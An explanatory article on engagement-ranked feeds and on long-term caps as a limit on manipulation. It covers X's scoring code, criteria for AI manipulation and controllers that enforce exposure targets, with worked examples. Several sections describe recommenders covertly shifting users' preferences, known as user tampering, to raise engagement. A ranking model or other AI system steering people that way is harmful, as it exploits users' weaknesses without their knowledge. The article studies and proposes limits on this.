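# Long-term constraints in recommender ranking as a limit on engagement-driven manipulation

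## How feeds rank for engagement and what manipulation means

A recommender system is software that picks items for a particular person, such as posts, videos or products, and ranks them. The main feeds of Facebook, Instagram, X and YouTube all use one. Most large platforms rank chiefly by predicted engagement, meaning user actions that a platform can record immediately, such as clicks, watch time, likes and shares. Ranking this way can reward content that exploits people's weaknesses or changes what they want. One possible safeguard is a long-term constraint, a requirement on the total of some quantity over many rankings, not on any single ranking. A cap is a long-term constraint that sets an upper limit, for example on how many dieting videos one person's feed may contain in a week. The period over which the platform counts, here a week, is called the window.

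### From candidates to a sorted feed

X (formerly Twitter) was the first very large platform to publish much of its ranking code, in 2023, so its "For You" timeline is the easiest feed to describe from the inside. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces each decision in the 2025 version, about 615,000 lines of code, from the finished timeline back to the component that made it. When a user opens the app, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from about 35 sources that look for suitable posts by strangers. A machine-learning model then estimates the probability that each candidate will get each of 15 kinds of response, such as a like, a reply or a repost. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to get a score, which further multipliers adjust. At the default settings,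 for example, a reply written by a stranger keeps 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of its score. Filters remove posts that are more than 48 hours old, already seen by the user or labelled unsafe. Finally, the software assembles the sorted posts and inserts advertisements.

X (2026) describes a newer ranking model in the notes to its May 2026 code release. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, but the sequence of steps is much the same. Other platforms work similarly. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) drew on a workshop with staff from seven platforms for *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. They report that the core of a ranking algorithm is typically a weighted sum of engagement predictions, often with hundreds of additional terms.

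The score of a post is S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ, where each p is the predicted probability of one response and each w is its weight. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out that the probabilities and weights differ in kind. The probabilities are forecasts, which can be right or wrong, and the weights express the platform's judgment of what each response is worth. In 2023 X's weights were 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. In an invented example, post A has a 1% chance of a reply, 5% of a repost and 30% of a like, so it scores 0.335. Post B has chances of 3%, 1% and 5%, so it scores 0.44 and ranks first. The weights that X published in August 2026 cut the reply weight to 5.0. With that change alone, and the same posts and user, A scores 0.25 and B scores 0.185, so A ranks first.

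Such figures go out of date quickly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted that platforms often adjust their weights, and that Twitter had already updated its file once since the original release. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a December 2026 thread by Mick, a user who follows the code releases, lists further changes since August.

### Implicit and explicit signals

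Platforms learn about users from two sorts of signal. They infer implicit signals from behaviour, such as how long someone watches a video. Users give explicit signals when they say what they want, for example by answering a survey or tapping "not interested". A like falls in between. Cunningham and colleagues count it as engagement because other users can see it and it does not directly control what the feed shows next.

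Implicit signals dominate largely because they are far more plentiful. Every view produces a watch time, but few people fill in surveys or change their settings. Most platforms at the workshop said that at most a few percent of users use ranking controls other than following accounts. Low use is weak evidence that the other users are content, since people often keep the default. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the option on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Platforms also have a commercial reason to rely on implicit signals. When several of them kept groups of users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years, those users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to keep coming back.

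However, behaviour is a poor guide to interest. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asked randomly chosen viewers how well a video matched their interests. The company's earlier rules for inferring interests had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that when they marked a video as a match, the viewer agreed less than half the time. A model trained on the survey answers reached 63.2%. Because the answers are "extremely sparse", in Meta's words, the model predicts what each user would have answered. The final scoring formula uses this prediction to give videos with a high predicted match a modest boost and move those with a low one down.

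X similarly puts a large negative weight on the predicted probability that a user will choose "not interested". An explicit signal therefore affects the ranking mostly as another prediction, which may be rough. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers.

Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarises a study of 715 X users that shows how far behaviour and stated wishes can differ. The researchers surveyed each user's values and compared the answers with posts from the user's algorithmic feed and from the feed that contains only accounts the user follows. Posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to get into the algorithmic feed than posts in line with them. This shows that X's ranking can treat anger as interest. It does not establish that people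 would prefer a feed without such posts, since someone may have good reasons to read opposing views.

### Four criteria for manipulation

A ranking can misread its users without manipulating them. Scholars have not agreed on a definition of manipulation, but *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts existing proposals by four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. It has intent if an observer can understand its behaviour as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This criterion separates systematic patterns from accidents and does not imply that the system is conscious or has moral status. Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. It distinguishes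 manipulation from persuasion, where the person generally knows that someone is trying to change their mind. For harm, the paper cites a test under which an action is harmful if the person would, on balance, have been better off without it.

Feeds meet the covertness criterion almost too easily, since hardly anyone knows why a given post appeared. Some definitions still rest mainly on covertness. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which is about language models, defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires. Intent is hard to establish without access to the model's internals, and the ranking models are among the 13 gaps that Bekavac and Mayer found in X's 2025 code.

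Judging harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which involves value judgments. People change without any recommender, often for the better, and it is unclear whether the right comparison is a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. Calling all deliberate influence manipulative would avoid this problem, but it would also condemn a tutoring program that orders exercises so that pupils learn more. Training incentives may be the most practical place to intervene, because designers can change them and Carroll and colleagues expect them to cause a significant portion of manipulative behaviour.

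A recommender can have such an incentive without anything like human motives. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the recorded engagement, and the platform sorts posts by those predictions. If sensational headlines attract clicks, the model learns to predict more engagement for posts with similar features, and the platform ranks them higher. Nobody has to plan this, and the model needs no concept of a reader's weakness. Carroll and colleagues regard the spread of angry posts and clickbait as consistent with this mechanism, though they think supply, demand and the shape of social networks probably contribute too.

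The incentive to manipulate users grows when the objective adds up engagement over many steps. A ranking then affects the reward both by drawing clicks now and by changing the user, which affects later clicks. A long sequence of recommendations might make a person addicted, even though no single one can. One example is a long video series that people keep watching because they have already spent so much time on it. The system may still not exploit this incentive, for instance because it has too little data to discover it.

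In 2023 several platforms seemed to be considering optimisation over long horizons, partly to reduce clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues observed that this could allow slower forms of manipulation that are harder to detect. The usual technique is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise its cumulative reward. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes it as still largely experimental in recommenders. Short horizons can also lead to manipulation, because engineers retrain and tune these systems repeatedly, and if they keep whichever version scores highest, they may select for manipulative strategies without knowing it. A long-term objective gives the system more to gain from changing users, whereas a long-term constraint limits some total regardless of the gain.

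### Three routes to harm

Ranking by engagement could harm people in at least three ways, and evidence about one of them says little about the others.

The most familiar concern is that the feed caters to impulses the user would reject on reflection. In a 2018 post that Cunningham and colleagues quote, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with content close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content." Li and Gao offer a mechanism based on a distinction between fast reactions (likes and reposts) and slow ones (replies and quotations). Among posts on X with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of engagement for low-credibility sources and 46.4% for high-credibility ones. Because the ranking score is a sum, many fast reactions can make up for a lack of slow ones. The classification is open to doubt, since a reply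 can be as impulsive as a like, and according to Stanford HAI's account of outrage on X, the ranking especially rewards replies.

A second possibility is preference shift, a change in what a user wants that the recommendations helped to cause. Some tastes are easier to serve than others, either because more content exists for them or because people with strong tastes engage more than people with mild ones. A system could therefore increase engagement by moving users toward those tastes. Researchers call it user tampering when a recommender raises future engagement by changing the user's preferences or opinions. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, stress that standard engagement metrics do not detect this change. A system that had completely overwritten a person's preferences would still appear to perform well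 as long as the person stayed engaged.

Harm can also come from repeated exposure to items that are each harmless on their own. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which may be fine for many people, but a feed full of them could do disproportionate damage to someone with an eating disorder. This need not involve manipulation in the full sense, since the person may have asked for the videos and the system may have no tendency to change anyone. A cap on exposure (the attention an item is expected to get from its place in a ranking, summed over rankings) addresses repetition directly. Its effect on impulsive choices and preferences is less certain, because both depend on which items a person sees and in what order, as well as how many.

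### Filters, weights and constraints

Platforms have four main ways to respond. They can remove items, as X does with posts older than 48 hours. They can change the weights or multipliers in the score, as Facebook did in 2021 when it stopped using predicted comments and shares to raise political posts' scores. They can constrain each ranking, for instance by allowing at most two videos on a topic among any twenty, or constrain the total across rankings over a window.

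Suppose someone opens a video app 15 times a day and watches 20 videos each time, none of which breaks any rule. If two of the 20 are about losing weight, that person sees 30 weight-loss videos a day, or 210 a week. Another user who gets the same mix but opens the app once a day sees 14 a week.

| Remedy | Heavy user, weight-loss videos per week | Light user, weight-loss videos per week |
|---|---|---|
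| None | 210 | 14 |
| Remove all videos on the topic | 0 | 0 |
| Halve their scores | Depends on the competing videos | Depends on the competing videos |
| At most 2 in each ranking of 20 | 210 | 14 |
| Cap of 50 per week | 50 | 14 |

A rule based only on the item must treat the first video the same as the two-hundredth, so it either allows all of them or removes all of them, including those that the light user watches without ill effect. The limit of two per ranking fails for a related reason, because the heavy user's feed complies with it in 105 consecutive rankings. A rule for single items could take into account how many similar ones the person has already seen that week, but it would then just be a way to enforce the weekly cap.

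Lowering a post's score moves it down the feed only if other posts then outrank it. If the user's interest in weight loss grows, the predicted probabilities rise too and may cancel the reduction. In simulations calibrated on posts from the 2024 US election, Li and Gao found that changing the weights did little to narrow the exposure advantage of low-credibility posts and sometimes widened it. A gate that held back any post with too few predicted slow reactions worked considerably better. But the gate checks each post separately, so it would not stop repetition.

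De Pasquale and colleagues make a more general case for applying rules over a time window. In their analysis of fairness toward users and creators, they argue that rules applied at a single point in time may be ineffective, because the continuing feedback between users and the ranking can bring the old disparities back. They also expect a requirement at every step to reduce short-run engagement more than one that can be met over a period. Both arguments apply to harmful content only by analogy, although the same feedback between users and the ranking occurs there.

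A weekly cap has its own weaknesses. The platform's classifier may miss weight-loss videos presented as healthy-eating advice, which then would not count towards the cap. The ranking may replace the capped videos with ones about cosmetic surgery. The user may also search for the missing videos or find them in another app. Averages can hide the problem too, so one YouTube recommender change mentioned by Cunningham and colleagues aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users with the most exposure.

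Platforms have almost direct control over exposure, but ranking changes have little effect on broad outcomes such as well-being. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a ranking change typically shifts these outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. They caution that such results do not prove that platforms have no effect on well-being, since experiments on individual users miss, among other things, how publishers adapt to the ranking. It is therefore unclear whether a constraint that reduces measured exposure also reduces harm.

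## Turning a long-term goal into rankings

A weekly cap applies to a total, but a platform has to finish each ranking before it knows what the user will ask for next. *Ranking with Long-Term Constraints* (Brantley, Fang and colleagues, 2024) sets out this problem in a general form and derives three controllers for it. A controller is a rule that uses progress so far to turn a long-term target into a decision for each ranking.

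Reinforcement learning could in principle pursue long-term goals directly. Brantley and colleagues object that this is hard to do on a large platform, hides important design decisions and can lead to user tampering. They prefer that people choose a few explicit targets and an algorithm meet them with the least loss of engagement, much as a central bank steers an economy through its interest rate. This division also makes effects easier to study. For example, estimating how a single number, the share of exposure given to small suppliers, affects the number of suppliers is far easier than estimating the effect of millions of separate rankings.

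### The target, the running total and the violation cost

Suppose a window contains T requests, for example 100 openings of a video app. On request t the platform shows a ranking that has a utility uₜ and makes progress cₜ towards a long-term goal. The utility is the sum of the items' relevance scores, which in a feed are mostly predictions of engagement, each multiplied by a weight that shrinks further down the list. One common choice gives the top three positions weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.5. Progress might be the exposure that the ranking gives to local musicians. If τ (tau) is the target for the whole window, the task is to

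maximise Σuₜ subject to Σcₜ ≥ τ,

where both sums run over all T requests.

Standard solvers can't handle this problem in this form, because the platform must choose the earlier rankings before the later requests arrive. The controllers therefore keep a running total, sₜ = c₁ + … + cₜ, which Brantley and colleagues call the state. The state contains everything about the past that matters for the goal, so the platform needs to store only one number per goal.

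A target may turn out to be impossible to reach, for instance because local musicians release very little that month, or it may cost more engagement than anyone would accept. The framework therefore uses a soft constraint, meaning one that the system may break at a stated price. This price is the violation cost, φ (phi), and the full objective becomes

Σuₜ − φ × max(0, τ − s),

where s is the running total after the last request. Each unit of shortfall costs φ, and going beyond the target earns nothing extra. If there are several goals, each has its own target and its own violation cost.

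Users, platforms and regulators could all set targets. Brantley and colleagues imagine a shopper who wants at least 30% of next month's purchases to come from local sellers, and a music service that gives local artists at least half of all exposure. For regulators, they cite Meta's settlement with the US housing department over who sees housing advertisements. They also describe caps on all users' expected exposure to spam and on the average number of push messages a single user gets per week.

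A cap can be written in this form by reversing the signs. If each sad video counts as −1, "at most 30 sad videos" means the same as "a total of at least −30". So cₜ is −1 when the platform shows a sad video and 0 otherwise, τ is −30, and the shortfall τ − s is the number of sad videos above 30. With a cap, the controller penalises items that are ahead of pace instead of boosting items that are behind, as it does with a minimum.

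### From a strict schedule to a changing penalty

The simplest of the three is the myopic controller. It spreads the target evenly over the window and treats every request as if it were the last. On request t it picks the ranking a with the highest value of

u(a) − φ × max(0, (t/T)τ − sₜ₋₁ − c(a)).

The controller applies the full violation penalty to any departure from the schedule. This is stricter than the goal requires, because only the final total counts and later requests could make up the difference.

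An invented example shows the waste. A platform shows one video per request for 100 requests, with a cap of 50 sad videos and a penalty of 10 per video over the schedule. On odd-numbered requests the best sad video scores 0.5 more than the best alternative, and on even-numbered requests only 0.1 more. By request 1 the schedule allows half a sad video. Showing one would gain 0.5 but exceed the schedule by half a video, for a penalty of 5, so the controller doesn't show it. By request 2 the schedule allows a whole one, so the controller shows it and gains 0.1. This repeats for every later pair of requests, so all 50 sad videos go to even-numbered requests, for a total gain of 5. Showing them on the odd-numbered requests would also have met the cap and would have gained 25.

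The stationary controller avoids this by replacing the fixed violation cost with a multiplier, a changing weight on the constraint that grows as the system falls behind its target. The derivation starts from a fact about the penalty. For any shortfall z, the penalty φ × max(0, z) equals the largest value that λz can take when λ (lambda) lies between 0 and φ. A positive z makes λ = φ the best choice and a negative z makes it λ = 0. The full objective therefore equals the smallest value, over the same range of λ, of

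Σuₜ − λ(τ − Σcₜ).

Once λ is fixed, this expression splits into one term per request. The controller can then maximise each term separately by picking the ranking with the highest u(a) + λc(a), without information about the future.

It still has to find a good value for λ. A standard technique from online optimisation is to alternate, first choosing a ranking with the current λ and then adjusting λ by a small step:

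λₜ = λₜ₋₁ + γ(τ/T − cₜ).

Here τ/T is the progress due on each request, and γ (gamma) is the gain, which determines how strongly the controller reacts. If λ starts at zero, the steps add up to

λₜ = γ((t/T)τ − sₜ),

which the controller then keeps between 0 and φ. The multiplier is thus proportional to the shortfall against an even schedule.

In the example of the alternating requests, suppose the gain is 0.5. The multiplier starts at zero, so request 1 gets a sad video. Before request 2, the total is half a video ahead of schedule, so the penalty is 0.25, which outweighs the lead of 0.1. Before request 3, the penalty is back to zero. All 50 sad videos go to the odd-numbered requests, and the platform gets the full 25.

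This efficiency could be a drawback when the cap is meant to prevent harm. The stationary controller tends to use the allowance where the capped videos attract the most engagement. If sad videos have their largest engagement lead over other videos when the user already feels low, the permitted ones will cluster at those times.

### A cap of 30 in 100 requests

Suppose that every sad video scores 0.9, every other video scores 0.7, and the cap is 30 sad videos in 100 requests. Without a cap, the platform would show 100 sad videos and collect 90 points of predicted engagement. With the stationary controller and a gain of 0.1, the penalty on a sad video is 0.1 times the running excess, which is the number of sad videos shown so far minus 0.3 for each past request. The platform shows a sad video whenever 0.9 minus the penalty is more than 0.7, which happens when the excess is below 2.

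The first three requests all get sad videos. Before request 4 the excess is 3 − 0.9 = 2.1, so a video that isn't sad ranks first. Before request 5 the excess is 1.8, and a sad video ranks first again. The feed soon settles at three sad videos in every ten. Of the 100 videos shown, 32 are sad, and engagement falls from 90 to 32 × 0.9 + 68 × 0.7 = 76.4, a loss of about 15%.

The total ends above the cap because the penalty applies only while the total exceeds the cap. Holding back the sad videos takes a penalty of about 0.2, which requires an excess of about 2 when the gain is 0.1. In general, the excess settles near the score lead divided by the gain.

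| Gain | Excess at which sad videos stop winning | Sad videos shown | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | 40 | 78.0 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 32 | 76.4 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 31 | 76.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 30 | 76.0 |

The overshoot does not grow with the length of the window. With a gain of 0.1 and a cap of 300 in 1,000 requests, the count would end at 302. A platform could also leave a margin by setting a target of 28 in 100 requests, and the count would end at 30.

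The violation cost φ matters more than the gain, because the multiplier can never exceed φ. If φ is below 0.2, the gap between the scores, the penalty is always too small to offset the sad videos' higher score, so the cap never changes the ranking. With φ at 0.1, the platform shows 100 sad videos, 70 more than the cap allows. This is the right choice under the stated objective, because it yields 90 − 7 = 83 points, compared with 76 for showing only 30.

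A soft cap therefore works only if the penalty for violating it exceeds the largest lead that the capped content can have. This is a problem for harmful content, because the cap matters most for the videos that a particular user finds most compelling, and those have the largest leads. A regulator that set the cap but let the platform choose the penalty would achieve little.

The way the controller limits the multiplier also affects how the sad videos are spread over time. Brantley and colleagues' formula calculates the excess from the whole running total, then limits the result to the range from 0 to φ. In the slides for a talk on the work, also called *Ranking with Long-Term Constraints*, the controller applies the limit after every step instead. Suppose the same user has no sad videos among the candidates for the first 50 requests and plenty after that. Under the running-total formula,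 the unused allowance builds up, so the user then gets 25 sad videos in a row, and the total again ends at 32. Under the version in the slides, the multiplier cannot fall below zero along the way, so the unused allowance does not carry over. The user never gets more than three sad videos in a row, and the total ends at 17.

Both versions roughly respect the cap, but they would feel very different to someone harmed by repetition. A cap on the total doesn't prevent bursts, so a platform worried about them would need a second cap over a shorter window.

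### Adding a boost and sorting

Engineers have long controlled machines with proportional control, which applies a correction proportional to the current error. *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank* (Morik, Singh and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to rankings, to make them fairer to the people and companies whose items compete for attention. In the paper's example, 51% of a news site's readers want only right-leaning articles and 49% want only left-leaning ones. A single ranking for everyone, sorted by average relevance, puts all ten right-leaning articles above all ten left-leaning ones, so a difference of two percentage points in demand produces a much larger difference in exposure.

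Their method adds a boost to each item's predicted relevance and then sorts:

adjusted score = predicted relevance + gain × error.

The error measures how far the item's group has fallen behind the best-served group in total exposure, relative to each group's average relevance.

Brantley and colleagues showed that this kind of rule, which at first looked like a rule of thumb, is a special case of the stationary controller, which picks the ranking with the highest u(a) + λc(a). If utility and exposure use the same position weights, this sum is the total over all items of each item's adjusted score (its relevance plus its boost) times the weight of its position. The weights shrink down the list, so sorting items from highest to lowest adjusted score maximizes the sum. The 100-request example uses the same calculation with the sign reversed, subtracting a penalty from 0.9 instead of adding a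 boost.

Morik and colleagues compare groups with one another, whereas Brantley and colleagues measure progress against a fixed target. Proportional control also normally has no penalty for violating the constraint, so its boost can grow without limit. If utility and exposure use different position weights, sorting may no longer give the best ranking. The stationary controller then solves a small optimisation problem whose solution is a mixture of rankings, and draws one of them at random. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that with such mixtures the constraint holds on average over the draws, but not in every draw.

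Morik and colleagues proved that, for any positive gain, the average disparity between groups shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/t. The proof assumes that exposure is scarce enough that ranking a neglected group first reduces the disparity. Relevance scores lie between 0 and 1, so once a group's boost exceeds 1, all of its items outrank those of the group that is ahead. This stops the accumulated gap from growing, so its average over all requests tends to zero as the number of requests increases. The overshoot of two videos in the 100-request example stays constant for much the same reason.

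Morik and colleagues warn that a high gain can make rankings oscillate, while a low gain makes the correction smoother but slower. A very high gain also has the same weakness as the myopic controller, because even a small excess blocks an item, however large its lead.

Their controller greatly reduced unfairness with a small loss in ranking quality, both in simulations with 30 news articles and 3,000 users and in simulations built from real ratings of 100 films from five studios. They found no evidence that a much slower method, which solved an optimisation problem for every ranking, performed better. Speed matters because a feed has to appear as soon as the user opens the app, and the controller only adds a number to each score before sorting, which takes almost no time.

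Advertising platforms already rely on related controllers. An advertiser's budget is a cap on total spending over a campaign, and *Analysis of Dual-Based PID Controllers through Convolutional Mirror Descent* (Balseiro, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes the widespread use of such rules to spread a budget over many auctions. Keeping a running total and adjusting a price is therefore routine engineering. A cap on harmful content is harder to implement, mainly because harmful content is harder to count than money.

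### Planning ahead with forecasts

The myopic and stationary controllers both aim for steady progress, but demand is rarely steady. De Pasquale and colleagues note that a news site may have more sports readers at weekends and more political readers around elections. A group of items that suits Monday's users can build up exposure on Monday and then need less on Tuesday, which reduces the loss of engagement. An even schedule loses part of this benefit because it also pushes for progress on Tuesday.

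The predictive controller replaces the schedule with forecasts of what will happen in the rest of the window. On request t it looks for the ranking with the highest value of

u(a) − φ × max(0, τ − sₜ₋₁ − c(a) − Ĉₜ),

where Ĉₜ is the forecast of the progress still to come. If the past, the present ranking and the forecast together reach the target, there is no penalty, however uneven the progress has been.

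To make the forecasts, the platform samples many possible windows from its past data while preserving patterns such as the time of day. It then works out, in hindsight, a good ranking policy for those windows and records how much progress that policy still has to make after each request. Any single forecast may be wrong, so the controller uses several, keeps a separate multiplier for each, and ranks with the average of the multipliers.

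Suppose, in the 100-request example, that sad videos are available only during the first 30 requests. The stationary controller shows 11 of them and leaves 19 of the allowance unused. A predictive controller with a correct forecast shows all 30, because no more will be available later. This adds 3.8 points of engagement and meets the cap exactly, but the user now sees 30 sad videos in a row. The stationary controller's even schedule spaced the videos out as a side effect, and better forecasting removes that protection.

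### Tests on recorded viewing

Brantley and colleagues tested the controllers on two main sets of recorded data and one artificial set. KuaiRec comes from the Chinese video app Kuaishou and covers 1,411 users. Unusually, nearly every user watched nearly every video, so researchers can look up how a user responded to almost any recommendation. The team kept the 2,062 videos that everyone had watched and based relevance on the share of each video that the user watched. TV Audience records, hour by hour, what about 13,000 people watched across 217 television channels. In the artificial data, eight items compete over 400 requests, with one pair becoming more relevant in the first half and another pair in the second.

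The comparison also included a controller that ignored the long-term goals and one, called the oracle, that had access to all future requests. The oracle's result marks the best that any controller could achieve.

| Data | Long-term goal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| KuaiRec | 1.1 and 3 times the usual exposure for two overlapping pairs of videos | Stationary and predictive about equal, both clearly better than myopic at high violation costs |
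| TV Audience | Twice the usual exposure for one late-night channel | Predictive best |
| Artificial | Minimum exposure for two pairs of items with demand at different times | Predictive close to the oracle |

The team tried violation costs from 0.01 to 100. At the low end, the controllers were practically indistinguishable because the long-term goal hardly affected the rankings. At the high end, all of them brought violations close to zero, but the myopic controller gave up the most utility to do so.

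The predictive controller's advantage depended on having a pattern to forecast. KuaiRec has no pattern over time, and there the predictive controller did no better than the stationary one. In another test, which used listening data from the music service Last.fm, one group of listeners supplied the first half of the requests and another group the second half. The predictive controller did worse when the team destroyed this pattern by shuffling the data it used for forecasting. The artificial data was an ideal case because the controller could base its forecasts on accurate information about future requests.

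Careful tuning also helped. The team updated the multiplier with a more elaborate rule than the fixed gain, and searched for the best settings separately for each data set, controller and violation cost. A live platform would need settings that stayed suitable as users and content changed.

The tests provide only limited evidence about harmful content, because every goal was a minimum and none was a cap. A cap uses the same mathematics with the signs reversed, but it has to hold back the items that the ranking favours most, whereas raising three obscure videos or a late-night channel displaces only a little popular content. The tests also measured only exposure and utility. Nobody saw the rankings, so the results cannot show whether anyone would have been better off.

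### What the controllers take as given

The tests assumed that the system knew how relevant each item was and which group it belonged to. Relevance errors lead the platform to use its allowance on the wrong videos, but the running total still counts what it showed. Label errors are more serious for a cap because they make that total wrong. If a classifier misses a quarter of all sad videos and makes no other errors, a feed with a recorded total of 30 really contains about 40. The controller can't correct this because it relies on the recorded total.

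In *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022) demonstrated the problem for limits on single rankings. When they gave each item in an artificial data set its most likely label and applied existing methods, the resulting rankings clearly broke the limits. Their own method uses the probabilities themselves, so an item with a 40% chance of belonging to a group counts as 0.4. They had to relax the limits slightly, by a factor of about 1 + 1/√k for the top k positions in the case of equal representation, and proved that no method can do much better.

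Since this slack shrinks as k grows, counting over a long window should help in the same way. If a user sees 60 videos that each have a 50% chance of being sad, the expected number of sad videos is 30 and the standard deviation is only about 4. Brantley and colleagues' cap on spam works this way, using an imperfect filter that gives accurate probabilities. But this calculation requires the errors to be independent. If creators learn to disguise sad videos, the errors all go in the same direction and a longer window does not average them out.

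The framework also assumes that requests do not depend on what the platform showed before, so it cannot capture how a sad video today might make the user want more sad videos tomorrow. A richer model, such as a constrained Markov decision process, could include such preference shifts. Brantley and colleagues leave these effects to whoever sets the target. De Pasquale and colleagues describe the area as largely unexplored and ask how to set these targets.

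Guaranteeing creators a minimum share of exposure illustrates the difficulty. In one example, a platform serves three groups of users, and a niche creator whom only the smallest group prefers gets under 5% of all exposure. Creators who get less than about 10% tend to leave, and if this one does, the value of the feed to that group falls from 0.9 to 0.2. Guaranteeing every creator slightly more than 10% keeps the niche creator on the platform. But it also forces the platform to show a third creator whom no group prefers, so a controller could meet the target perfectly and still show users content that none of them wanted.

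Another complication with caps on individual users is that the controllers need to know T, the number of requests in the window. A platform can predict its total traffic fairly well, but not how often one person will open the app this week. If it plans for 100 requests and the user makes 200, a penalty based on 0.3 sad videos per request lets through 62 of them instead of about 30. The error is largest for heavy users, whom the cap is most likely meant to protect. Basing the schedule on the share of the week that has passed would avoid this.

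*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta now runs on Instagram and Facebook, which deals with part of the problem with a count that fades. The system lists a user's apparent interests in plain language and lets the user add or suppress topics. Promoting every video that matches a newly added topic could flood the feed, so the system counts how much the user has recently seen on each topic, from any source, and promotes the topic less when the count is high. Older exposure gradually drops out of the count, so there is no fixed number of requests to predict and no moment when the allowance resets. Under a cap of 30 sad videos per calendar week, by contrast, a user could see 30 on Sunday night and another 30 on Monday morning.

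In a six-day randomised comparison, Guo and colleagues updated the count in real time instead of once a day and also recalibrated how strongly it reduced promotion. Their measure of days on which a topic flooded the feed fell by 15.4%. Both groups of users had some version of the count, so the result shows only the benefit of improving it. The system also limits only its own promotion of topics that users have asked for, so it resembles a harm cap but is not one. Suppressing a topic comes closer, since it amounts to a cap of zero. A separate experiment extended the suppression to similar videos and cut same-day reappearances of suppressed topics by 11.8%, so the existing filter had evidently been missing some of them.

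Targets can be learned from data instead of set by people. Rastogi, Saito and Joachims (2025), in *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*, observe that earlier methods take the long-term intervention as given, and they propose learning it. In their method, a fast level learns to rank from clicks. A slower level uses data on whether users return the next week or renew a subscription to choose how to modify those rankings, for example how strongly to push down suspected clickbait. This long-term feedback is scarce, so the method first learns as much as it can from clicks. In one numerical illustration with 50 parameters, learning 49 of them from clicks reduced the need for long-term data by about 98%.

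Return visits are a better sign of satisfaction than clicks, but people also return to things they wish they could give up. A platform that tuned a cap on sad videos to increase return visits would loosen it for the users whom sad videos bring back, so the cap would depend on how much the platform gains from exceeding it.

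## What the mathematics guarantees

A mathematical guarantee about a controller covers every sequence of requests that meets its assumptions, including the worst one, while tests on recorded data, like those of Brantley and colleagues, show only how the controller performs on those data. Most guarantees for long-term constraints come from online convex optimisation, the study of algorithms that must make each decision without information about later ones.

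In each of T rounds, the algorithm picks an action xₜ, such as the share of sad videos in a ranking. Only afterwards does it receive the reward uₜ(xₜ), for example engagement, and the constraint value gₜ(xₜ). The constraint value is positive if the action uses more than that round's part of the allowance and negative if it uses less. Two totals measure the result:

regret = Σuₜ(x*) − Σuₜ(xₜ)

violation = Σgₜ(xₜ)

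The action x* is the fixed action that meets the constraint and, in hindsight, earns the most reward, so regret is the reward the algorithm loses by not knowing the future. "Convex" roughly means that a mixture of two acceptable actions is also acceptable, which lets the algorithm improve in small steps.

Both totals should grow more slowly than T, so that the average loss and the average violation per round shrink towards zero as the window gets longer. An algorithm with a total violation of 0.1T exceeds the allowance by a tenth of a unit per round on average, however long it runs.

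### An impossibility result

Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, proved that no algorithm can always achieve this if the constraint may change arbitrarily and x* only has to meet it in total. Their proof uses a small game, translated below into a feed with invented labels. Harm must average no more than zero.

| | Easy request | Risky request |
|---|---|---|
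| Sensational video | 1 point, harm −1 | 1 point, harm +1 |
| Plain video | 0 points, harm −1 | −1 point, harm −1 |

Suppose an opponent chooses the requests and starts with a long run of risky ones. If the run never ends, the platform breaks the limit by showing only sensational videos. To be safe, it has to fill half the feed with plain videos, which brings its average reward down to 0. The opponent then sends an equal number of easy requests. The platform earns 1 point on each, so its overall average is 0.5. But because half of all requests were easy, showing a sensational video every time would have met the limit exactly and earned 1 point per request.

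In the proof, the opponent switches earlier, once the share of sensational videos has fallen to three quarters, which is enough to limit the average to at most 7/8. Mannor and colleagues also calculated the most an algorithm can guarantee under a single constraint, which in this game is 0.5 when half the requests are risky. A platform faces the same dilemma when a user has a bad week and the platform cannot tell whether a good one will follow, even though real users are not opponents.

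Later work mostly avoids the problem by weakening the benchmark. One common approach compares the algorithm only with fixed actions that meet the constraint in every round. Always showing sensational videos breaks the constraint at the first risky request, so the algorithm is no longer compared with that policy. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (Yu, Lee and Lee, 2026) calls this benchmark "rather restrictive" and uses one that must meet the constraint only on average, but assumes that the constraints come from a fixed distribution. *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) uses an intermediate benchmark that must stay within budget over windows of K rounds.

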